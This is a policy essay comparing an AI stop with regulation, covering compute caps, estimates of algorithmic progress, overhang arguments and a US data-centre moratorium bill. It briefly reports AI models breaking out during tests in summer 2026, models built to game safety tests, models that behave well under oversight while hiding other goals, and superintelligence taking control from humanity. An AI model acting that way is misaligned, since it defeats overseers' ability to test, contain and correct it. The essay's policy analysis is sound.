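Krueger uses "stopping" to mean a treaty to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, which is one of the strictest options. He uses "easier" to mean an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He considers what would happen after governments signed, not whether anyone could persuade them to sign. His example is an agreement between the United States and China, because he thinks competition between them is the main obstacle to serious rules. Neither government would feel safe unless it was confident that the other wasn't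 secretly building very powerful AI.

He also briefly objects to compulsory safety tests. A test is presumably meant to stop a developer whose model fails it, so anyone who supports the tests should be ready for a stop, unless they are confident that every model will pass.

### Permitted uses and tests that don't work yet

If the United States and China allowed some AI work and banned the rest, each would have to know where the world's chips were and check that no significant share of them was doing banned work. A stop would also require tracking chips, but Krueger thinks this gets harder if factories keep making them, because some could go missing from any shipment. If the United States lost some chips, China would have to decide whether they were really lost. Krueger fears that the dispute could escalate quickly, even to war.

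Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. The simplest rule is a list of approved models that anyone may run, with a ban on training new ones. Krueger considers this a kind of stop already, but he doubts that it goes far enough. People could use the approved models to do AI research, or make a model more powerful without any training by giving it better tools. Rules about what users may ask a model would be even harder to enforce, since a forbidden project can consist of innocent-looking parts.

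If the list had to change as developers released new models, the two governments would need a common standard of safety. Krueger thinks existing tests are too poor to provide one, because no set of them can show that a model won't "go rogue", and a developer can build a model to pass particular tests. Each government would also prefer tests that favoured its own models. Requiring every model to pass both countries' tests might not help, because gaming the other side's tests may be easier than writing tests that nobody can game.

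The break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during tests, support his view of the state of testing. If companies can't reliably contain a test, two rival governments are unlikely to trust their security to tests.

### Breakout time

Krueger then considers a state that decides to break an agreement. Its breakout time is the time between that decision and its possession of dangerous AI. If the agreement permits AI under conditions, the state already has the chips, data centres and models, and can announce that it is leaving. Training a more powerful model might take months, but if it were enough to fine-tune an existing model or use one in a forbidden way, the breakout time could be days or even seconds. Other governments would have to resolve a security crisis in that time. Engineers have proposed technical locks to prevent unauthorised use of chips, but Krueger considers them immature and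 expects that the United States or China could get around them.

A state without chips or chip factories would have to rebuild the supply chain before it could resume frontier AI development. Krueger thinks this would probably give other governments years to negotiate, which is plausible given how long even one new factory takes to build today. But the argument assumes that no state has kept a hidden stock of chips. A state that had could resume development much faster, and its rivals would have no chips with which to respond.

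Other advocates of strict limits would keep the chips and accept a shorter breakout time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants AI development halted. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP but allowing existing models to keep running in monitored data centres.

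Whether this is safe depends on what the existing models can do. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) would permit their use because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. His answer would change if a model could do AI research by itself. Inspectors would then have to watch even small clusters, because running a model takes so few chips. Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because a state could probably never prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

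### Easier to enforce, but better?

Krueger ends with three positions he considers coherent. The first is that states can't regulate AI internationally in any way that appreciably slows it. The second is that a stop would work, but so would milder policies that keep more of AI's benefits. The third, which he would bet on, is that only a stop would work. He leaves out the view that stopping is too hard, so governments should regulate instead.

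One reader replied that the view is coherent, since someone might accept that regulation is harder to enforce and still prefer it for other advantages, such as keeping the benefits of AI. The reader also asked why Krueger sets aside a government's refusal to sign because it is a political problem, but takes into account its later decision to cheat because that is a problem of incentives. Krueger answered that he imagines choosing a policy by magic and then having no control over how people behave. He admitted that he had not worked this out to his own satisfaction.

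His approach is reasonable for comparing how well two policies would hold up, but it leaves out the largest disadvantage of a stop. Legislatures have already passed light rules, while Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement like theirs doesn't exist yet.

Another reader, commenting on *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, defended compulsory safety standards. The reader argued that standards would keep commercial companies developing AI where regulators could see them, whereas a pause would leave the work to rogue actors and secret projects. The standards could require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The reader asked what might happen if AI companies spent half their resources on safety cases. The reader thought legislatures could pass such standards in time, but that support for a pause was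 far from ready. Steadily stricter standards might even be the best route to a stop if AI proved unsafe, in the reader's view.

Krueger doesn't oppose other regulation. He thinks a stop would let each country regulate according to its own values with less worry about falling behind. His argument is about agreements between rivals, so it is compatible with a domestic duty to report incidents. But it casts doubt on the hope that such duties could grow into an international system that keeps everyone safe while development continues, because that would require someone to invent much better tests soon.

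### How a compute cap wears out

Many proposals would leave the chips in place and only limit the size of training runs. Better methods wear such a cap away. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *a* each year, a system that needs C FLOP today will need C/a^t after t years. It fits under a cap of K FLOP after

t = ln(C/K) / ln(a) years.

A dangerous system that needs 10^26 FLOP today would exceed the 10^24 cap that Scher and colleagues propose by a factor of 100 (C/K = 100). If the compute it needs falls by a factor of three each year (*a* = 3), a developer could build it without breaking the rule after 4.605/1.099, or about 4.2, years. To prevent that, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

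The number of chips needed falls in proportion to the compute used in training. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At half that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 25,000 H100s for three months. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 250 for the same time, far fewer than a frontier data centre holds.

Scher and colleagues add a lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP. Training runs between this threshold and the cap would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The compute needed to match our 10^26 system would take twice as long to fall to the lower threshold as to the cap, about 8.4 years if *a* is 3. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the cap to become more capable, perhaps much more, even before an agreement took effect. Some good models already used compute just above the cap. Training DeepSeek-R1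 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so even at the slow rate, developers could match either model under the cap in about a year and a half. The proposal therefore also bans research that would make the cap ineffective.

A looser cap, set at the size of the largest training runs so far, is close to the American law that Karnofsky thought would probably be good. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) find that the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. Such a cap would then slow progress by a little less than half. But their range for the contribution of algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the cap might remove most of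 the progress or hardly any of it.

A cap in only one country would do less. Scher and colleagues think an American halt might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

### How fast methods improve

Published central estimates of *a* run from about 3 to 60. The researchers behind them used different data and measured somewhat different things.

The standard older figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's loss L to its number of weights N and its amount of training data D:

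L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. They replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year, so a model from 2020 counts as larger than a model from 2015 with the same number of weights. They fitted this equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year. The nine-month doubling time cited earlier in the report is similar, at about 2.5-fold a year. Dario Amodei's guess in 2025, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), was about fourfold a year.

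The popular threefold figure is uncertain. With updated data, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. The method also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given date, which is false. One of the researchers who produced the figure calls this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and writes that correcting the assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

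Ho and Denain's team used test scores instead of loss. Individual tests soon become too easy to distinguish new models, so the team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, with a score of 50 percent when the two are equal. They then related capability to training compute F:

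capability = k ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in one generation share a training method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

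The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by Aaron Scher. He chose a series of score levels on an index that averages ten tests. For each level, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall in the compute needed was 16-fold a year across the levels, while an average with weights he chose himself gave nearly 60-fold. The results for single levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the exact numbers are unreliable, and Scher does not rely on them. He expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

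Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* appeared in full, disputed the method. One thought the enormous spread showed that the method was unreliable, and suspected that developers had tuned newer models to the tests. This reader also pointed out that many newer models use more compute on each answer, which a training figure leaves out, and suspected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the result fell from nearly 60-fold to 44-fold and the median did not change, and the reader withdrew the objection about those two models. The reader still agreed that threefold was too low, and predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold between September 2025 and September 2026.

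Scher measured catch-up, or how soon others can match an existing capability with less compute. Those developers already know the capability is possible, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The catch-up rate is right for systems that already exist when a cap begins, but it is probably too fast for systems nobody has built, because there is no larger model to learn from. A cap should therefore stay effective for longer if it is adopted before a dangerous model exists than if it is adopted afterwards.

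The table applies each rate to a system that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Years until it fits under 10^24 FLOP | Years until it fits under 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI's best guess (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
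| MIRI, median (2025) | 16-fold | 2 to 200 (around an overall guess of 20) | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| MIRI, weighted average (2025) | 60-fold | as above | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The ranges matter more than the central figures, because on Epoch AI's range alone, the 10^24 cap could keep the system out for anywhere from 14 months to six and a half years. On any of the central estimates, a cap would keep out today's largest systems for a few years at most, if methods kept improving at the same rate after it began.

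### Would a cap slow the methods too?

AI methods might not keep improving if computing power stopped growing. Developers discovered the methods of the past decade while their computing power was growing very fast, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that if compute had never become cheaper, most of the clever ideas would not have happened, because researchers would not have done the trial and error behind them.

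*Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2025) tried to account for that gain. First they changed one component of a small Transformer at a time to measure how much compute each improvement saved. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

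They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the team estimated that an early Transformer had a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, multiplied that gain by 3.7, and its benefit also grows with the size of the run. Everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

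If this is right, much of the apparently steady flow of inventions was a couple of old ideas that helped more as training runs got larger. A cap would cut off that source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. At 10^16 FLOP, they think methods may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, or 1.35-fold a year. At that pace, it would take about 15 years before the 10^26 FLOP system could be trained under the 10^24 FLOP cap.

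That figure is an extreme case, because the cap would allow runs a hundred million times larger. The evidence is also thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the team extended some results across five orders of magnitude. The team took its estimates for better data from other work and left out everything since 2023. Developers under a 10^24 cap would also keep the gains from the Transformer, since the cap is above the scale at which the team calculated them. The next such idea is what matters for the cap, and nobody can measure it yet.

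Better data may explain much of the progress too. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often synthetic text, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do. A compute cap wouldn't directly limit what a company spends on data.

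*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a more general model, in which researchers need computing power for the experiments that produce new ideas. It measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of this length. But this result depends on the assumption that new ideas come from compute-heavy experiments, so it is not evidence for that assumption. The model also includes the compute used for experiments, most of which a cap on large runs would not restrict.

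The best evidence against a large slowdown is Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Half of the improvements would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on eight H100s. A quarter used hardly any FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would use as much compute as 25,000 such projects.

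Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work that tests whether an idea still helps in a large model, and whatever the leading companies keep secret. Among improvements that needed significant compute, the amount used was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap might then slow progress more, though researchers who were short of compute would use it more carefully. Barnett deserves credit for publishing this at MIRI, where a finding that caps also hold back algorithms would have been more convenient.

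The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A small team invented the Transformer on eight chips, but most of its value appeared only in much larger runs. Under a cap, researchers could still have such ideas but would find it harder to tell which were good. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many improvements that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. So a cap would probably slow the development of new methods without stopping it, though nobody knows how large the slowdown would be. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the view that development would continue, citing DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite limits on its developer's hardware.

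A limit on the total number of chips would slow research more than a cap on single runs, because it would also restrict experiments. Even so, Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Even if regulators lowered a cap, researchers would still know the methods they had already found.

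### What training thresholds miss

The threefold estimate covers pre-training only. Developers improve a model further in post-training, which often takes much less compute. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study that found individual post-training techniques usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. The best-known recent advance is the reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before it answers. On science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

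A single new technique that gives a tenfold gain covers half the distance, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^26 and 10^24 FLOP. If pre-training methods improved threefold a year, that technique would cut the life of the cap from 4.2 years to 2.1. The AI Act also counts compute used after pre-training, but this helps little if the technique needs little compute. The higher estimates in the table already include some of these gains, so adding the full tenfold to them would be partly double-counting.

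Reasoning models also do better when they spend longer on a question. That work happens after training, so a count of training compute doesn't include it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most laws on frontier AI assume that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capability. The AI Act counts the "cumulative compute used" for a model's training, and he thinks regulators would have to stretch those words quite far to cover reasoning. At the time, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs. Researchers disagreed about whether pre-training was reaching a limit, but the gap in the laws exists either way.

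This gap is worse for a cap than for a threshold. The European Commission can also designate models by capability, so it can still regulate a model that its threshold misses. A cap that prohibits runs based only on their FLOP has no such backup. Limits on chips would work better, because long reasoning needs chips too. Barnett notes that a model that became dangerous only after a great deal of computation might need a large cluster that inspectors already monitored.

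Developers can also divide one training run among many small sites. In principle, a cap of 10^24 FLOP still applies to the run as a whole, but under the agreement that Barnett describes, inspectors would monitor only clusters above a certain size. Exempting smaller clusters is safe only if nobody can combine enough of them to train a dangerous model. Barnett treats this as something that would become a danger if techniques for training across many sites improved enough.

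Algorithmic progress makes this easier. Once the system fitted under the cap, the sites would together need only about 250 H100s instead of 25,000. Regulators could lower the size at which monitoring begins, but they would then have to inspect many more owners, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI.

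## The case that a partial ban makes matters worse

Some critics of partial bans think that a ban that lasted a few years and covered only training runs, or only one country, would leave the world in more danger when it ended than if nobody had tried it. Much of their case took shape in 2023, in arguments over an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, who would use the time to write shared safety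 rules with outside experts. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other AI research, and models already on the market, could continue.

The Pause letter did not lead to a pause. Sam Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In May he told the Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Gary Marcus, in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, pointed out that GPT-5 was essentially the only thing the letter would have paused. OpenAI could therefore have complied with the letter without changing much.

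The organisers came to value the letter for other reasons. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, discussed shifting the "Overton window", the range of ideas people take seriously. A year after the letter, the institute acknowledged that the pause had not happened but saw a great deal of momentum.

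Later in 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but Astral Codex Ten's blog post about the debate, *Pause For Thought*, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. After the pause, everyone would be back where they started, except that chips would be faster and any developer that had ignored the pause would have gained ground.

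Some participants wanted a better-designed pause. One idea was to delay it until just before dangerous AI appeared, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study, but people might not recognise that moment. David Manheim preferred to pause until governments had set up a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Others wanted a total stop, while Nora Belrose argued against any pause.

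### Belrose's argument

Belrose's essay for the debate, *AI pause will likely backfire*, is about the pause governments would probably adopt rather than the best one imaginable. She expects it to cover some Western countries but not others. She also expects it to stop the training of new models but not the development of better chips, because chips have many other uses.

Belrose argues that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so people who want safe AI have to build a model, watch how it behaves and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no more powerful than GPT-4. She thinks the field had already been in a similar position before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked mainly on theory, much of which she considers useless or misleading. Daniel Filan objected in the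 debate that some of the early theory was right and had anticipated the direction of later research.

Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. Belrose calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times as great after twenty. During a pause, developers could not use that power to train better models, so it would accumulate as an overhang, meaning capability that they would gain all at once when the restriction ended.

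Belrose fears this jump more than anything else about a pause, and she attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to such jumps. When progress is gradual, each model is only a little more capable than the last, so people can find its faults while the faults are still manageable and use older, well-tested models to help check it. After a sudden jump, the new model might be far more capable than anything its makers had tested, and they might get only one chance to correct it.

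She also predicts that some companies would break the law by training on rented computers abroad, and that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause. Governments there would spend more on AI in the hope of overtaking. As those countries caught up, the pausing countries would face pressure to end the pause quickly, which would make the jump worse.

She is confident in carrying on partly because developers can read and change every weight in a model, whereas nobody can read or rewire a human brain in detail. Training adjusts those weights directly towards the behaviour the developer rewards. She thought this was already working well in 2023. Several participants replied that a model might behave well towards people who have power over it while its real goals were different.

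The break-ins of summer 2026 count against her view that alignment was going well. They also fit her claim that people learn about alignment faults by running capable models, although Hugging Face and three other organisations were harmed in the process.

### A two-year freeze, worked through

The following figures are an illustration, and the growth rates are assumptions. Suppose governments forbid all new frontier training runs for two years. During that time, the compute that a developer can afford for one run grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. When the freeze ends, developers can increase their effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by

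5² × 3² = 25 × 9 = 225-fold.

If the largest run before the freeze used 10^26 FLOP, the first run afterwards could use 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. With the better methods, it would achieve what would have taken 2.25 × 10^28 FLOP before the freeze.

At 15-fold growth a year, developers would have reached the same level in the same two years without a freeze. The freeze therefore doesn't make the resulting models more capable, but it removes the intermediate models in which Belrose expects people to find and correct the faults.

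The size of the jump depends on what else governments freeze.

| What stops for two years | Growth in affordable compute | Gain from better methods | Jump when the freeze ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | 25-fold | 9-fold | 225-fold |
| Training runs and chip production | None | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Training runs, chip production and research | None | None | None |

The figure in the middle row is slightly too low, because a developer could still divert chips from its customers to a larger training run.

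The 225-fold figure also assumes that companies keep buying chips they can't yet use for frontier training. At Belrose's doubling time, better hardware accounts for only a 1.7-fold increase over two years, and the rest of the 25-fold increase has to come from higher spending. If companies stopped raising their budgets during the freeze, the jump would be about 16-fold at first. At the same growth rates, the six-month pause requested in 2023 would have produced a much smaller jump of just under fourfold.

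Under a compute cap, unlike a complete freeze, developers can use better methods as soon as they find them, in runs of the permitted size. The ninefold gain would then arrive gradually during the two years, and only a 25-fold jump in compute would come at the end.

The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a ban that stops only training. Someone who accepts it could conclude that governments should stop chip production and research as well. Krueger's proposal to dismantle the chip supply chain would remove most of the overhang, as would the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues want. Belrose rejects this conclusion for a reason independent of the overhang. She thinks that enforcing a global ban would create too great a risk of permanent tyranny.

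### Would developers catch up?

The jump also depends on whether developers can skip the steps they missed. Zach Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of progress in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In the first model, a developer that resumes work after a pause quickly catches up to where it would have been. In the second, progress resumes at its old speed, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years and no jump occurs. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

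If a model as large as GPT-4 would have been nearly as good had somebody trained it in 2018, then compute is most of what matters, and a developer with enough chips can catch up. If it would have been much worse, developers also need the experience they gain from earlier training runs. Stein-Perlman expects that experience to matter, so that a run of 10^28 FLOP should go better for a company that did one of 10^27 the year before.

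AI progress also leads to more progress. New models earn money that pays for larger ones, attract researchers, and help those researchers with their work. A pause would interrupt this, so he thinks a complete catch-up is less realistic than it first appears.

Even a large overhang causes a jump only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. The restriction might end suddenly because the law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government lifts it in a panic about a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman advises regulators to plan for the end of a ceiling before they impose it, and suggests raising it gradually.

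Belrose considered a gradual ending and thought it would not fully solve the problem. The illustration partly supports her. Suppose regulators raise the ceiling in small steps over the four years after the two-year freeze. For developers to catch up completely by the end, effective compute must grow by six years' worth in four, which means 58-fold a year instead of the normal 15-fold. That is still much gentler than a single 225-fold jump. Regulators could avoid any acceleration by raising the ceiling 15-fold a year, but they would have to keep it in place for as long as they wanted to avoid the jump. Belrose's worry that politicians would rush the job applies to both plans.

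### Evidence from other technologies

Other technologies offer little support for the idea of a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports no good example of a technology that was interrupted by an outside event while its main inputs kept improving, and that then quickly returned to its old trend. The search covered several hundred graphs of technological progress, using 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries.

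The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, though it did not quite return to its earlier trend. Progress in fibre-optic cables did return to its earlier trend after a slow period, but technical difficulties had caused the delay, so this case provides little evidence about the effects of a ban.

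The post suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. After a temporary halt to some genetic experiments in 1974, for example, scientists resumed the work under strict guidelines. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher quoted earlier) similarly writes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that some moratoriums end quickly while others become permanent. A ban also drives away investors and researchers, who may be slow to return. If the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs also improve more slowly. This applies to AI, which is a very important market for AI chips, but not to racing cars, which were never an important market for jet engines.

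This last reason is weaker for a ban that covers only training. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, and customers would still want to use its models during a pause, so companies would still have a reason to buy chips. The search is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because few of those technologies had an interruption of the right kind. It gives good reason to doubt that a pause normally leads to a jump, but is only weak evidence that a jump won't happen.

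### Would a ban push researchers towards better methods?

Some people fear that a ban on expensive training runs would encourage researchers to look for cheaper methods. If a law forbade runs that cost more than, say, $10 million, large companies might shift effort from scaling up to improving algorithms. A few people suspect that such a law could even bring powerful AI slightly sooner.

For that to happen, the extra effort would have to speed up improvements in methods a great deal. At the rates in the illustration, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a ban. If training compute stopped growing, methods would have to improve 15-fold a year instead of threefold to keep up, which is about two and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A smaller speedup could still make the overhang worse. If a complete two-year freeze led researchers to improve methods fourfold a year, the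 jump at the end would be 400-fold (25 × 16).

Stein-Perlman doubts that a ban would shift much effort from scaling up training to inventing better algorithms, though he offers his reasons as guesses. He suspects that people who work on scaling can't easily switch, and he doesn't think a lack of money is holding back research on algorithms. A company that could have improved its algorithms faster would also have had good reason to do so already. A ban might also delay the improvements that depend on large scale.

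No government has banned large training runs, so nobody has tested the claim directly. The nearest case is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier although American export controls restricted its supply of chips. This fits the claim but doesn't show that the restriction caused DeepSeek's improvements, because efficient methods also save money for companies with plenty of chips. The MIRI finding that half of 36 important improvements needed very little compute suggests that researchers could continue their work under a ban, but it doesn't show that they would work faster.

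### Leicht and the pause that could pass

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a political objection in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), which he wrote the week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building new AI data centres. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. The ban would last until Congress passed a set of protective laws, and the bill would also forbid exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable protections. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* describes the bill's text as more scattershot than Sanders's statements about AI safety.

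Leicht argues that even people who are mainly worried about catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. The best methods need nearly all the available compute, so there is little overhang. Several private companies lead the field and act as some check on one another, and democracies control most of the chip supply chain. A pause could end these conditions, and the next attempt to build advanced AI might start under worse ones.

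He also thinks a pause could pass only with support from the populist left and the populist right, along with people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. These groups have more voters and lobbyists than the people worried about extinction, who would lose whenever the details required a compromise. Congress might ban construction but leave out the export controls, or allow companies to keep developing models for internal use.

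Politicians would also want a victory before the next presidential primaries, while a treaty would take years. Leicht therefore expects Congress to pass the domestic ban first and leave the treaty for later. Money, chips and researchers would then move to other countries, and a single country that refused to join could become the new centre of AI development. He considers a pause without an enforceable treaty worse than no pause.

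*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, argues that this scenario is oddly narrow because safety advocates would need enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to shape it. The critic expects national security officials to oppose a ban that applied only to America, and the president to either veto it or negotiate an international one.

Leicht answered that this prediction also depends on narrow conditions. The officials would have to be strong enough to hold up a popular law for months or years while they negotiated, but too weak or uninterested to kill it. He also doubted, convincingly, that a president would veto a bill that 60 senators supported, because the president would face the same public pressure. The critic still thought that a pause would succeed mostly in a world where people widely understood that AI might replace humanity, and that those people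 would want an international pause.

They also disagree about what a pause is for. Leicht compares it to reshuffling the cards when you already have a good hand. The critic wants time to improve the situation, and thinks any overhang would matter far less than the acceleration once AI does research without people. But the time helps only if somebody uses it, and one reader of *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* who wanted something done was unsure that anyone would use a pause for safety work.

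Supporters might defend the bill as a way to widen the debate even if it never passes, but Leicht replies that a radical proposal helps only when moderates are ready with a milder version. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours. Leicht would rather begin with transparency rules and independent audits, then add narrow measures for whatever problems the audits find. The critic asks what Leicht would do if an audit found a system too dangerous to build. Krueger sees the same gap in compulsory safety tests.

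The bill gives each side some evidence. Its sponsors included export controls, so the safety advocates had not lost that argument, and a reader of Asterisk called it the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering. But Leicht points out that American export controls do nothing about chips already abroad or supply chains that relocate. A construction ban would create less overhang than a freeze on training. Developers could keep using their existing data centres, and they would need time to build new ones after the ban ended, so the extra compute would arrive gradually.

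By August 2026, possible Democratic candidates for president were behaving much as Leicht had predicted. When Axios asked about Sanders's idea of halting AI, Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data-centre bill and declined to comment on the idea itself (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on data-centre construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, though that would leave developers free to build in the other 47 states.

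## What strict enforcement would consist of

Advocates of strict enforcement believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or permanently taking control from humanity. Scher and colleagues add that AI companies are not on course to learn how to make such a system safe before they build one. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, so their argument doesn't require extinction to be likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

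The case is much weaker for anyone who rejects this premise. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. For those who share Lee's view, strict enforcement would give up a lot and may prevent nothing. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the benefits of better AI, end the American lead and hurt financial markets. They reply that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and AI-assisted biological weapons. But they think humanity could probably survive those dangers, which alone would hardly justify a halt that might last for decades.

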